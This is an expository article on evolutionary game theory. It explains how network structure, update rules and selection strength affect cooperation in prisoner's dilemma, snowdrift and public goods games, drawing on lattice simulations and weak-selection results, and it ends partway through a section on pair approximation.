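# How Network Structure and Update Rules Shape Cooperation in Multi-Player Games

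## Games, networks and rules for changing strategy

Evolutionary game theory is the study of populations whose members play games with one another and whose strategies spread or disappear according to the payoffs they earn. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought it into biology in the 1970s, and economists, physicists and computer scientists have since taken it up. It assumes much less about its players than classical game theory, in which each player works out the best move by reasoning about an opponent who is doing the same. An agent in an evolutionary model has a strategy, collects payoffs with it, and now and then changes it by some simple rule, usually by copying another agent. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, interpret the copying step either as genetic reproduction, in which successful types leave more offspring, or as cultural learning,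 in which people imitate those who do well. The same mathematics describes both, which is why this literature uses the terms "birth" and "death" even for models of imitation.

Cooperation is behaviour that lowers the payoff of the agent who performs it and benefits others. Much of the field is about when a population of agents who each pursue their own payoff ends up cooperating. In the standard games, cooperation does poorly if everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. But animals mostly meet the animals nearby, and people mostly deal with people they know. A network describes who meets whom, and an update rule describes how agents change their strategies. The level of cooperation depends on the combination of the two.

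### Games between two players

In the donation game, each player decides whether to help the other. A cooperator gives up c so that the other player receives a larger benefit b, while a defector does nothing. With b = 5 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 0. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator loses 1. Helping lowers a player's payoff by c, whatever the other player does. Two players who care only about their own payoffs therefore both defect and earn 0, although each would earn 4 if both cooperated.

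The donation game is the simplest kind of prisoner's dilemma. The four payoffs are usually written R (the reward when both cooperate), P (the punishment when both defect), T (the temptation to defect against a cooperator) and S (the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector). Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. In the donation game, T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c.

If S is larger than P, so that T > R > S > P, the game is a snowdrift game. *Evolutionary games on graphs* (Szabó and Fáth, 2007) explains the name with two drivers on opposite sides of a snowdrift, who can each shovel or stay in the car. Getting home adds b to a driver's payoff, and clearing the road alone subtracts c. Two shovellers split the work and get b − c/2 each. A lone shoveller gets b − c while the other driver gets b, and if both stay in their cars they get nothing. Each driver does better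 by staying in the car if the other shovels and by shovelling if the other stays, so defecting becomes less attractive as defectors become more common. In a third game, the stag hunt (R > T > P > S), each player does best by doing whatever the other does.

### Games in groups

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of G players either puts an amount c into a common pool or keeps it. The pool is multiplied by a synergy factor r and shared equally among all G players, whether or not they contributed. If m players contribute, a defector earns rcm/G and a contributor earns rcm/G − c. A player gets back only a fraction r/G of their own contribution, so they lose by contributing when r is below G, while the group as a whole gains when r is above 1. The dilemma exists when r is between 1 and G, and with G = 2 it is again a prisoner's dilemma.

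Payoffs in this game increase linearly with the number of contributors, but in many group games they don't. In pool punishment, for instance, payoffs can depend only on whether the group contains at least one punisher, so adding a second doesn't change them.

To cover such cases, Wang, Perc and Szolnoki (2024), in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, write down the payoffs of a general game with n strategies and k + 1 players. An agent's payoff depends on its own strategy and on the line-up of its k co-players, that is, on how many of them use each strategy. Who uses which does not matter. Counting the possible line-ups is then the textbook problem of distributing k identical balls over n distinct boxes, and the answer is

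(k + n − 1)! / [(n − 1)! k!].

A game with five players and three strategies has 15 possible line-ups of four co-players, and so 3 × 15 = 45 payoffs. A pairwise game with two strategies has 4. The number of payoffs grows only as 2(k + 1) with two strategies and k co-players, and as n² in pairwise games with n strategies. The general game therefore becomes unwieldy because it combines large groups with many strategies.

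### Two meanings of "pairwise"

In this literature, "pairwise" describes both games and update rules. A pairwise game is a game between two players. Pairwise comparison is an update rule in which an agent compares its payoff with that of one neighbour before deciding whether to copy. A model can have either without the other, so a result about "pairwise interactions" may not involve pairwise comparison. Wang and colleagues let agents earn their payoffs in groups and then revise their strategies by pairwise comparison. In the main model of *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, by Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), agents play the donation game two at a time, but all the neighbours of a vacant place compete for it at once.

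### Networks and the payoffs agents earn on them

A network here consists of nodes, with one agent on each, and links between agents who interact. An agent's degree, k, is its number of neighbours. In a regular network all agents have the same degree: 2 on a ring, or 4 on a square lattice where agents interact only with those directly above, below and beside them. A well-mixed population is a network in which every agent is linked to every other. Usually the same links determine whom an agent plays and whom it can copy, but these links can also differ (*Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*).

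In a pairwise game, an agent uses one strategy against all its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. In the donation game, a cooperator with k neighbours, i of whom cooperate, earns bi − ck, and a defector with j cooperating neighbours earns bj. Some models average over neighbours instead, as *Evolution of cooperation in an epithelium* does for cells in a tissue. The choice only rescales all payoffs by the same factor on a regular network, but it matters a good deal when a few agents are very well connected, because adding up payoffs lets those agents earn from many more games.

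Group games also need a convention for who forms a group. Usually, each agent hosts a game for itself and its k neighbours. Every agent then plays k + 1 games, its own and those of its neighbours, and so affects the payoffs of its neighbours' neighbours. On the square lattice, each agent plays five games of five players each.

### Selection strength

Most update rules turn payoff into fitness, a positive number that sets how likely a strategy is to spread. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, define the fitness of an agent with payoff π as F = 1 − w + wπ, where w lies between 0 and 1. Many later papers use

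F = exp(βπ),

which stays positive even if the payoff is negative. Both w and β measure selection strength, and for small values the two definitions amount to the same thing, since exp(βπ) is then close to 1 + βπ. At β = 0 payoffs have no influence and strategies spread by luck alone, a process that geneticists call neutral drift. Weak selection is the limit just above zero.

Ohtsuki and colleagues give the standard defence of weak selection, which is that the game under study is only one of many things that contribute to an individual's success. This is plausible for genes, but less obviously right for people who can see one another's earnings and are trying to do better. Weak selection is also practical because it lets theorists treat payoffs as a small correction to neutral drift, which they understand completely. Nearly all the exact results on networks depend on this approximation.

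### Five copying rules

*Imitate the best.* An agent looks at its own payoff and those of all its neighbours and takes the strategy of whoever earned most:

new strategy of i = strategy of the agent with the largest π among i and its neighbours.

Martin Nowak and Robert May used this rule in their 1992 lattice simulations. It is deterministic and depends only on the ranking of payoffs, so a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 100.

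*Pairwise comparison.* An agent i picks one neighbour j at random and copies j's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)]).

Physicists call this S-shaped curve the Fermi function, and often write 1/K in place of β and call K the noise. *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) used the name "pairwise comparison" for this process in well-mixed populations. Equal payoffs give p = 1/2. If the neighbour is ahead by 1, p is 0.5025 at β = 0.01, about 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99995 at β = 10. At any finite β, an agent will sometimes copy a neighbour who is doing worse. Even when β is infinite, the rule differs from imitating the best, because the agent compares payoffs with only one neighbour, who may not be the most successful.

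*Death-birth.* A random agent dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place in proportion to their fitness. The chance that a cooperator fills it is

(total fitness of the cooperating neighbours) / (total fitness of all neighbours).

In the cultural reading, an agent gives up its strategy and chooses among those of its neighbours. Its own payoff plays no part.

*Imitation that includes oneself.* This is the death-birth rule with one more competitor, the agent's present strategy. The chance that a defector becomes a cooperator is

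(total fitness of the cooperating neighbours) / (total fitness of all neighbours + the agent's own fitness).

Ohtsuki and colleagues observe that it is equivalent to the death-birth rule on a network where each agent is also its own neighbour. Papers often call it "imitation", though agents imitate others under all five rules.

*Birth-death.* An agent reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, in competition with the whole population, and its offspring takes the place of a random neighbour. The chance that agent i replaces a particular neighbour in a given step is

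(Fᵢ / total fitness of the population) × (1/kᵢ),

where kᵢ is the number of i's neighbours. The fitness of the neighbour who loses its place matters only through the total. In a well-mixed population this is essentially the Moran process, a standard model of population genetics.

Death-birth and birth-death each have a variant in which fitness affects who dies instead of who reproduces. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* uses a capital letter to mark the step that fitness affects, so the two rules above become "death-Birth" and "Birth-death". In papers that omit the capitals, the names nearly always refer to these two rules.

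To illustrate the differences, suppose that on a large square lattice everyone to the right of a vertical line cooperates and everyone to the left defects, and that they play the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. A defector on the line has one cooperating neighbour and earns 5. That neighbour has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 × 5 − 4 = 11. The defector's other neighbours are two more defectors on the line, who each earn 5, and one behind it, who earns 0. The defector now has a turn to revise its strategy.

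| Update rule | Agents whose payoffs count | Chance of becoming a cooperator, β = 0 | Chance of becoming a cooperator, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the best | itself and all neighbours | (rule has no β) | 1 in every case |
| Pairwise comparison | itself and one random neighbour | 0.125 | 0.16 |
| Death-birth | all neighbours | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Imitation including oneself | itself and all neighbours | 0.20 | 0.34 |

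For the death-birth rule, the cooperator's fitness is exp(1.1) = 3.00 and the defectors' are 1.65, 1.65 and 1.00, so the cooperator's share of the total is 3.00/7.30 = 0.41. The table omits the birth-death rule because players don't revise their strategies under it. A defector keeps its place until a neighbour's offspring replaces it. Under this rule, the cooperator is exp(0.6) = 1.8 times as likely to replace this defector as the defector is to replace the cooperator. Cooperators do better on a straight front, where each has three other cooperators beside it, than on ragged fronts or in small clusters.

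None of these rules can bring back a strategy that has died out, because nobody is left to copy. Rules under which agents work out a best reply or learn from their own past payoffs do not have this limitation.

### All at once or one at a time

A model must also specify when agents update their strategies. Under synchronous updating, all agents compare payoffs and change strategy at the same time. Under asynchronous updating, one random agent revises at a time, and N such steps count as one unit of time in a population of N agents. Death-birth and birth-death rules are asynchronous by construction, while imitating the best is usually paired with synchronous updating. The two kinds of timing can produce quite different spatial patterns. Szabó and Fáth consider synchronous updating reasonable where generations or seasons synchronize agents, and asynchronous updating more suitable for most social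 systems. In an intermediate scheme, each agent revises in a given round with probability μ. Updating is synchronous at μ = 1 and in effect asynchronous as μ approaches 0.

### Measuring cooperation in the whole population

The frequency xᵢ of a strategy is the fraction of agents who use it at a given moment. Researchers who run simulations usually measure the long-run level of cooperation, which is the frequency of cooperators averaged over many rounds after the population has settled down. Theorists more often work with the fixation probability, the chance that cooperation spreads from a single cooperator to everyone in a population of defectors.

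In a well-mixed population with two strategies one can calculate it exactly, and Traulsen and Hauert go through the steps. Let φⱼ be the chance that j cooperators eventually take over. In each step their number rises by one with probability Tⱼ⁺, falls by one with probability Tⱼ⁻, or stays the same, so

φⱼ = Tⱼ⁺φⱼ₊₁ + Tⱼ⁻φⱼ₋₁ + (1 − Tⱼ⁺ − Tⱼ⁻)φⱼ.

Rearranging gives φⱼ₊₁ − φⱼ = γⱼ(φⱼ − φⱼ₋₁), where γⱼ = Tⱼ⁻/Tⱼ⁺. Each gain in the chance of takeover is thus γⱼ times the one before it. All N gains together must add up to 1, because φ is 0 with no cooperators and 1 with N of them. Hence

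φ₁ = 1 / (1 + γ₁ + γ₁γ₂ + … + γ₁γ₂⋯γⱼ), with j = N − 1 in the last term.

If payoffs do not matter, every γⱼ equals 1 and a lone cooperator takes over with probability φ₁ = 1/N. This is the field's benchmark, and selection favours cooperation if φ₁ is above 1/N.

In the same donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, 100 well-mixed agents now average their payoffs over everyone else and revise by pairwise comparison. A cooperator always earns c + b/(N − 1) = 1.05 less than a defector, where the second term arises because a cooperator cannot receive its own help. Each γⱼ is then exp(1.05β). At β = 0.01, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 0.0057, compared with a benchmark of 0.01, while a lone defector among cooperators takes over with probability 0.016. At β = 0.1, the cooperator's chance is about three in a million. So under weak selection a disfavoured strategy still takes over fairly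 often, and "selection favours cooperation" can be true even if a lone cooperator nearly always fails.

The recursion doesn't work on most networks, because it matters which agents cooperate and not just how many. The 1/N benchmark still holds, however irregular the network. Under neutral drift, the whole population eventually descends from one of the N agents alive at the start, so their chances of being that ancestor add up to 1, and an agent in a random position has a chance of 1/N on average. Many papers also compare a lone cooperator's chance of taking over a population of defectors with a lone defector's chance of taking over a population of cooperators. If mutations are rare, this comparison shows whether the population spends more of its time all cooperating or all defecting.

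Selection strength determines whether the long-run level of cooperation or the fixation probability is the better measure. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, show this with a prisoner's dilemma on a 100 × 100 lattice under the death-birth rule. At selection strength β = 0.01, the population drifts quickly to all cooperators or all defectors. The average level of cooperation over many runs is then the share of runs that end in full cooperation, so the two measures agree. At β = 0.1, cooperators and defectors persist side by side in shifting patches, and the fraction of cooperators fluctuates around a steady value. A finite population whose members only copy one another must eventually become uniform, but this can take so long that the steady value is more useful.

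### The well-mixed baseline

For a very large well-mixed population chance averages out and an equation takes over. Suppose agents revise by pairwise comparison. An agent with strategy j looks at one with strategy i about as often as the reverse, in proportion to xᵢxⱼ. The two copying probabilities differ by tanh[β(πᵢ − πⱼ)/2], where πᵢ is now the average payoff of strategy i, and under weak selection this is nearly β(πᵢ − πⱼ)/2. Adding up the net flow into strategy i from all the others, and absorbing the constant β/2 into the unit of time, gives the replicator equation for n strategies:

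dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄),

where π̄ is the average payoff in the population. A strategy spreads if it earns more than the average and declines if it earns less. Other copying rules lead to the same equation or to close relatives of it. Szabó and Fáth derive it from a rule under which agents copy only more successful agents, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff.

In the donation game, the fraction x of cooperators changes at the rate dx/dt = −c·x(1 − x). This rate is negative whenever the population contains both cooperators and defectors, so cooperation dies out unless everyone cooperates at the start. In the snowdrift game, cooperators and defectors earn the same when the fraction of cooperators is (b − c)/(b − c/2), and the population moves towards that mixture from either side. With b = 2 and c = 1, two-thirds of the agents cooperate in the long run.

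More strategies or larger groups allow many more outcomes. The frequencies of three strategies can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and those of four can change chaotically. In group games, average payoffs are polynomials in the strategy frequencies rather than straight lines. Gokhale and Traulsen (2014), in *Evolutionary multiplayer games*, give (d − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ as the upper limit on the number of isolated equilibria in which all strategies are present, for d players and n strategies. A pairwise game therefore has at most one such equilibrium, whatever the number of strategies, while a five-player game with three strategies can have up to 16.

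The ordinary public goods game has none of this richness. Take groups of five with r = 3 and c = 1. If everyone contributes, each player earns 3 − 1 = 2, and if nobody does, each earns 0. A single defector among four contributors earns 12/5 = 2.4, while the contributors earn 1.4. Switching from defection to contribution adds 3/5 to one's own share and costs 1, a change of 3/5 − 1 = −0.4, and that is so whether the other four all contribute, all defect or do anything in between. The replicator equation becomes

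dx/dt = −0.4·x(1 − x).

A population that starts with 99% contributors falls to 1% after about 23 units of time, and its average payoff, which is 2x, drops from 1.98 to 0.02. Defectors earn more than the contributors around them throughout, even as the average payoff keeps falling. In a large well-mixed population, only a synergy factor above 5, the group size, would make contributors increase instead. That threshold is the baseline for judging whether a network helps cooperation in this game.

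## Lattice simulations, 1992 to 2009

In a large well-mixed population that plays the prisoner's dilemma, agents who copy more successful agents end up defecting. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May put the game on a square lattice and found that cooperators could survive there indefinitely. Their agents had no memory and could not recognise, avoid or punish anyone. Each agent either cooperated with all its neighbours or defected against all of them, and then copied the highest earner nearby.

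### Clusters on a square lattice

Nowak and May reduced the payoffs to one parameter, b. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns b against a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero, so R = 1, T = b and S = P = 0. Here b is the temptation to defect, not the benefit in the donation game. When b is above 1, the game is a borderline prisoner's dilemma, because S equals P instead of lying below it. According to Szabó and Fáth, making S slightly negative does not change the qualitative results.

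Cooperators can hold out on a lattice where each agent has four neighbours. Suppose cooperators fill one half and defectors the other, with a flat border between them. A cooperator on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while a defector on the border has one and earns b. As long as b is below 3, every defector on the border sees a cooperator who earns more than any defector in view, so the whole row switches to cooperation and the border advances one row. The cooperators on the border keep cooperating because the cooperators behind them earn 4.

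A lone defector in a field of cooperators does much better than one on a border. It earns 4b, while the highest-earning cooperators next to its neighbours earn 4, so all four neighbours copy it if b exceeds 1. This produces a cross of five defectors, in which the middle one earns nothing and each of the four arms earns 3b. The cooperators around the cross still have cooperating neighbours who earn 4, so they copy an arm only if 3b exceeds 4. The cross therefore stops growing after one generation if b is between 1 and 4/3, and spreads further if b is above 4/3.

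Over a wide range of b, cooperators spread along straight borders, while defectors spread from isolated positions. A defector earns less as more of its neighbors defect. A lone cooperator earns nothing and disappears at once, but in a 2 × 2 block each cooperator earns 2. The defectors beside the block earn b, so the block grows if b is below 2.

In most of their runs, Nowak and May gave each agent eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones, and also had it play against itself, which earns a cooperator one point and a defector nothing. A cooperator on a flat border then earns 6 and a defector 3b, so cooperators advance if b is below 2. (Without self-play, they earn 5 and 3b, and the limit is 5/3.) For b just above 1, the lattice settled into a fixed pattern of mostly cooperators with scattered single defectors. For b between 9/5 and 2, the pattern never settled, because cooperators kept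 advancing along straight borders and defectors along irregular ones. The share of cooperators still stayed around 0.32, almost regardless of how many there were at the start. In a well-mixed population with the same payoffs, it would have been zero.

### Updating one agent at a time

Nowak and May's agents all updated their strategies simultaneously. Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance, of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, argued in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993) that the result depended on this. They reasoned that societies and ecosystems seldom have a global clock, so a simulation with one may produce patterns not found in nature. They repeated one of Nowak and May's runs on a 99 × 99 lattice that started with a single defector. With synchronous updating, they obtained the same symmetrical, ever-changing pattern. When agents updated one at a time, all of them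 were defecting within about a hundred generations, and this happened whenever the starting population contained at least one defector.

The four-neighbour border helps show why timing matters. When all agents update together, the border advances in a straight line. When they update one at a time, a single defector on the border switches first. The defectors on either side of it then have two cooperating neighbours and earn 2b instead of b, while their best-paid cooperating neighbour still earns 3. If b is above 3/2, they no longer switch. The border becomes ragged and stalls at values of b for which a synchronized border would keep moving.

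Huberman and Glance also tried a version in which agents updated one at a time but acted on outdated scores. Some cooperation returned, and it increased with longer delays.

Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that the benefit of spatial structure did not depend on one kind of simulation. In papers that year, they tested triangular and cubic lattices, agents scattered at random over a plane, and copying rules that involved chance. Cooperators and defectors still coexisted in many of these settings, but without the straight borders and symmetrical patterns.

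A later comparison of many games suggests that both sides were partly right. In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2009), Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez ran each of their models with both synchronous and asynchronous updating. Under the imitate-the-best rule, the timing made an important difference only in one corner of the snowdrift games, where T is above about 5/3 and S below about 0.3. Huberman and Glance's game lies in that corner, so they were right about the case they tested, but it was an unusual one. Under proportional imitation, in which agents copy a random neighbour only if it earned more, with a probability proportional to its lead, the results were nearly the same either way. Wang, Li and Szolnoki describe asynchronous updating, the method Huberman and Glance preferred, as the mainstream of later simulation work.

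### Noisy copying

To imitate the best, an agent has to compare everyone nearby without making a mistake. Szabó and Tőke used a simpler rule in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (1998). One random agent at a time decided whether to copy one random neighbour by pairwise comparison, with noise K. At K = 0.1, an agent copies a neighbour who earned 0.1 less than itself about 27% of the time.

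In simulations where each player played four neighbours and itself, with K = 0.5, everyone ended up cooperating if b was below 1.27, cooperators and defectors coexisted if b was between 1.27 and 1.66, and cooperators died out above that. At K = 0.1, cooperators survived up to b = 1.85.

In the deterministic model, a few defectors always remained in fixed places when b was above 1. Noise allows full cooperation because it makes these defectors move and eventually disappear. A lone defector converts a neighbour, the two then lower each other's payoffs, and one of them soon switches back. If the original defector switches back, the defection has moved by one site. These small groups of defectors drift, merge when they meet, and sometimes vanish by chance during a copying step, until none is left.

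Near the upper threshold, it is the cooperators who live in small colonies that drift, merge, split and die. Their frequency falls to zero roughly as the 0.58th power of the distance to the threshold. Physicists call this law directed percolation, and it also describes how an epidemic dies out in simple lattice models. It holds for many systems with different local rules, so we can infer little about the game from how cooperators disappear.

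The amount of cooperation that survives depends much more on the details of the model. On Nowak and May's lattice, with eight neighbours and a game against oneself, cooperators died out before b reached 1.4 at every noise level that Szabó and Tőke tried. When players imitated the best scorer in their neighbourhood, cooperators had survived up to b = 2. The game against oneself matters at least as much as the update rule. On the four-neighbour lattice without it, Szabó and Fáth put the threshold at only b = 1.073 for K = 0.4, about the best noise level for cooperators. Cooperation survives there only if defecting against a cooperator yields at most 7% more than cooperating.

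Cooperators do best at an intermediate noise level. At b = 1.03, they survive on this lattice only if K lies between about 0.08 and 1.15. High K hurts them because copying becomes so random that payoffs hardly count. Low K, which makes copying very accurate, hurts them only on networks with few triangles (sets of three agents who are all neighbours of one another). On networks where overlapping triangles run through the whole population, such as the triangular lattice or the square lattice with eight neighbours, cooperators survive even as K approaches zero. In a network of triangles that meet at their corners, for example, three mutually linked cooperators earn 2 each and a defector touching one of them earns b. If b is below 3/2, the trio is stable and can lead to another trio forming next to it.

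### A lattice that lowers cooperation

By the early 2000s, most researchers believed that spatial structure helps cooperation. Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli then studied the snowdrift game, in which cooperators can persist even without spatial structure, and reported in *Nature* in 2004 that a lattice often reduced cooperation.

In *Cooperation in structured populations* (2004), an online companion to the article, Hauert rescales the payoffs so that R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r. Here r = c/(2b − c), where c is the cost of shovelling and b is the benefit. In a well-mixed population, the share of cooperators settles at 1 − r. On the lattice, the share was higher than this for small r but lower for medium and large r. Beyond a certain r, cooperators died out on the lattice, although some would have survived in a well-mixed population.

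In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators form compact clusters whose members gain more from one another than they lose at the edges. In the snowdrift game, an agent does best by doing the opposite of its neighbours. A defector next to a cluster of cooperators earns more than they do, so defection spreads into the cluster and leaves thin, branching filaments of cooperators. Pieces that break off, even single cooperators, can survive because a cooperator surrounded by defectors still earns 1 − r from each of them.

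Roca and colleagues explain the same point in terms of local and global shares of cooperators. On a network, an agent's payoff depends on the share of cooperators among its own neighbours. In the snowdrift game, the two strategies earn the same when this local share is 1 − r. Copying makes neighbours alike, so the local share around competing agents tends to be higher than the share in the whole population. Cooperation therefore settles at an overall level below 1 − r. In a stag hunt, the same clustering helps cooperation. Cooperators need a certain local share to earn more than defectors, and some neighbourhoods reach it even if the whole population doesn't.

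On EvoLudo, a website of interactive simulations, Hauert reports that the contrast between the two games holds under both synchronous and asynchronous updating and on several lattice shapes. Update timing mattered in a variant where each agent cooperates with some probability instead of always or never. In that variant of the snowdrift game, the lattice raised cooperation under asynchronous updating and lowered it under synchronous updating, the reverse of what Huberman and Glance's example would suggest.

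The 2004 result also conflicted with a 1996 study in which Timothy Killingback and Doebeli put an equivalent game on a lattice and found more cooperation than in a well-mixed population. In *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (2005), Doebeli and Hauert called it an unambiguous conclusion that spatial structure promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but they added that the range of payoffs for which cooperators persist is rather small.

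### Hubs

Every agent on a lattice has the same number of neighbours, but in many social networks a few people have far more contacts than the rest. Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco (2005) therefore simulated scale-free networks, in which the number of agents with k neighbours falls off as a power of k, so most agents have few neighbours and a handful of hubs have very many. With an average of only four neighbours per agent, cooperation stayed high over the whole range of b they examined, a result no lattice had come close to under noisy copying.

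Szabó and Fáth explain the effect with a small example. Two hubs are neighbours, and each has 49 other neighbours, about half of whom cooperate. One hub cooperates and the other defects, with b = 1.5 and payoffs added up. At first the defecting hub earns about 38 and the cooperating hub about 25. Both earn far more than the agents around them, who play few games, so many of those agents copy them. As the cooperating hub's neighbours become cooperators, its payoff climbs towards 49. The defecting hub's payoff collapses because the neighbours who copy it stop cooperating. The cooperating hub is soon the most successful agent in the area, and the other hub copies it.

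Simulations of whole networks fit this account. Cooperation was most common among the agents with the most neighbours, and it dwindled when researchers cut the links between hubs. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) extended the work to the other social dilemmas and found that more variation in the number of neighbours favoured cooperation in all of them. *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (2018) suggests that clustering can also protect cooperators. Many real networks have both hubs and many triangles, as if their members lived in a hidden space where nearby agents tend to be linked. Cooperators in such networks form clusters in that space, much as they do on a lattice.

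The two-hub mechanism requires agents to add up their payoffs from all their neighbours. If they average the payoffs instead, a cooperating hub can earn at most 1, while a defector with only a few neighbours, all cooperators, earns b. The hub's neighbours then have no particular reason to copy it. When Wu and colleagues ran the simulations with averaged payoffs in 2005, most of the rise in cooperation disappeared.

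Whether payoffs should be added up depends on what they represent. Adding them makes sense if every contact is a further opportunity and a hub can take part in fifty games while others take part in four. It makes less sense if time or effort is limited, or if maintaining a contact reduces a player's payoff. The claim that hubs promote cooperation therefore rests partly on the assumption that well-connected players earn more. Experimenters later tested the claim with people.

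### Comparing games, networks and rules

By this time, nobody could compare the many findings in the literature, because each paper used its own game, network and update rule. Roca and colleagues set out to vary these one at a time. They fixed R = 1 and P = 0 and varied S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.05. The resulting grid of 1,681 games covers the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game, the stag hunt and games in which cooperation is always the better choice. They simulated each game 100 times with 10,000 agents, on lattices with four, six and eight neighbours. They then repeated the simulations on random networks in which agents had the same number of neighbours but no spatial arrangement, to separate the effect of space from the effect of having few partners.

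The update rule mattered more than researchers had expected. The table shows the effect of a lattice with eight neighbours per player, compared with a well-mixed population, under two update rules.

| Game | Proportional imitation | Imitate the best |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | cooperation rises strongly | almost full cooperation |
| Snowdrift | cooperation falls somewhat | cooperation rises markedly |
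| Prisoner's dilemma | hardly any effect | cooperation rises markedly |

This explains the contradictory results for the snowdrift game. Killingback and Doebeli, like Nowak and May, had players imitate the best, whereas Hauert and Doebeli used a rule like proportional imitation. The finding also undermines the best-known claim in the field, because among the rules tested, only imitating the best substantially boosted cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Szabó and Tőke's cooperators survive noisy copying, but only in a thin strip along the edge of the prisoner's dilemma region, where S is zero and T is not far above 1, so their survival has little effect on the result for the region as a whole.

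Hauert had made a similar comparison in 2002 and concluded that the benefit for the prisoner's dilemma was almost independent of the update rule. Roca and colleagues attribute the disagreement to run length. They estimate that a population on Hauert's 51 × 51 lattice needs well over a thousand steps to settle, but his simulations stopped after 48.

*On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj, 2011) proves what happens under synchronous proportional imitation on a ring that starts with a random mix of strategies. A large population almost certainly ends up all defecting if T is greater than S + 1, and all cooperating if T is smaller. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is above 1 and S is below 0, so T always exceeds S + 1 and defection wins. In the snowdrift game, either outcome is possible, but except at borderline payoffs, the two strategies do not coexist indefinitely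 as they do in a well-mixed population. The ring is an extreme case because each agent has only two neighbours, but the result shows that local interaction alone does not guarantee any cooperation.

Imitating the best is deterministic, so a flat border between cooperators and defectors moves as a unit, and the payoffs on either side determine the outcome for the whole lattice. With eight neighbours, a cooperator on a flat border earns 5 + 3S and a defector earns 3T, so cooperators advance if T − S is below 5/3. A 2 × 3 block of cooperators in the initial population is enough to start this process, so the result hardly depends on how many cooperators there are at the start. Under proportional imitation, borders become rough and no single configuration determines the outcome, and in the stag hunt the initial number of cooperators does matter.

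The other important factor was clustering, the probability that two neighbours of an agent are also neighbours of each other. It is zero on the square lattice with four neighbours, 0.4 on the triangular lattice with six and about 0.43 on the square lattice with eight. With four neighbours, lattices and random networks gave similar results. With six or eight, lattices had much larger effects than random networks. On a clustered lattice, an agent who has just copied a cooperator often shares neighbours with that cooperator, and those neighbours are probably cooperators too. Earlier modellers had disagreed about whether spatial arrangement matters, largely because some had used four neighbours and others eight. Rewiring about 1% of the links at random, which greatly shortens the paths across a lattice but leaves most triangles in place, had almost no effect on the final outcome.

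Roca and colleagues also varied the strength of selection, using pairwise comparison on the lattice with eight neighbours. At β = 10 the results resembled those of proportional imitation: cooperation rose greatly in the stag hunt and fell by a smaller amount in the snowdrift game. At β = 0.1 both effects were much weaker and about equal in size. At this weaker selection, an agent copies the neighbour it compares itself with about half the time, so a local cluster of cooperators disperses before its higher payoffs can help it grow much.

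## How the update rule changes the effect of a network

The simulations showed that a lattice can greatly increase cooperation under one update rule and barely change it under another. In 2006 and 2007, theorists derived formulas for this difference in the limit of weak selection. Ohtsuki and colleagues analysed the donation game on large regular networks, where every agent has k neighbours. They found that the update rule affects when a lone cooperator's chance of taking over exceeds the neutral benchmark of 1/N.

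| Update rule | Selection favours cooperation if | On a square lattice with k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | b/c > k | b/c > 4 |
| Imitation including oneself | b/c > k + 2 | b/c > 6 |
| Birth-death | never | never |
| Pairwise comparison | never | never |

The last row comes from Ohtsuki and Nowak, who showed that pairwise comparison is equivalent to the birth-death rule in this analysis.

### A border on a ring

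The differences are easiest to see on a ring, where k = 2. The descendants of a lone cooperator form an unbroken row, so the number of cooperators can change only at its two ends. The four agents nearest one end earn the following payoffs.

| | Inner cooperator | Border cooperator | Border defector | Inner defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 2b − 2c | b − 2c | b | 0 |

Under the death-birth rule, if the border defector dies, the border cooperator and the inner defector compete for its place, and the cooperator has the advantage if b − 2c > 0. If the border cooperator dies, the inner cooperator competes with the border defector and has the advantage if 2b − 2c > b. Both conditions simplify to b/c > 2, so above this ratio the row of cooperators tends to grow.

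Under pairwise comparison and the birth-death rule, the border moves only when one of the two border agents replaces the other. Each receives b from one cooperating neighbour, but the cooperator also loses 2c, so the defector has the advantage however large b is.

If agents include themselves when they imitate, the border defector competes with its two neighbors for its own place. Under weak selection, the cooperator wins more than a third of the time only if it earns more than the average of the three. This requires b − 2c > (2b − 2c)/3, or b/c > 4. Competition for the border cooperator's place leads to the same condition.

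### Pair approximation

With more than two neighbours per agent, a cluster of cooperators can break into pieces of too many shapes to list. Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore used pair approximation, which tracks only how common each strategy is and how often each pair of strategies occurs among neighbours. Let x be the fraction of cooperators, q(C|C) the chance that a random neighbour of a cooperator also cooperates, and q(C|D) the chance that a random neighbour of a defector cooperates.

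Under weak selection, x changes much more slowly than q(C|C). If payoffs had no influence, switches to cooperation would be as common as switches to defection, so x would have no tendency to rise or fall. Weak selection makes x drift slowly, at a rate proportional to the selection strength w. But copying makes neighbours alike even when payoffs have no influence, so q(C|C) quickly settles at a value that depends on the current x. We can therefore calculate q(C|C) as if there were no selection, then use the result to find the direction in which x drifts.

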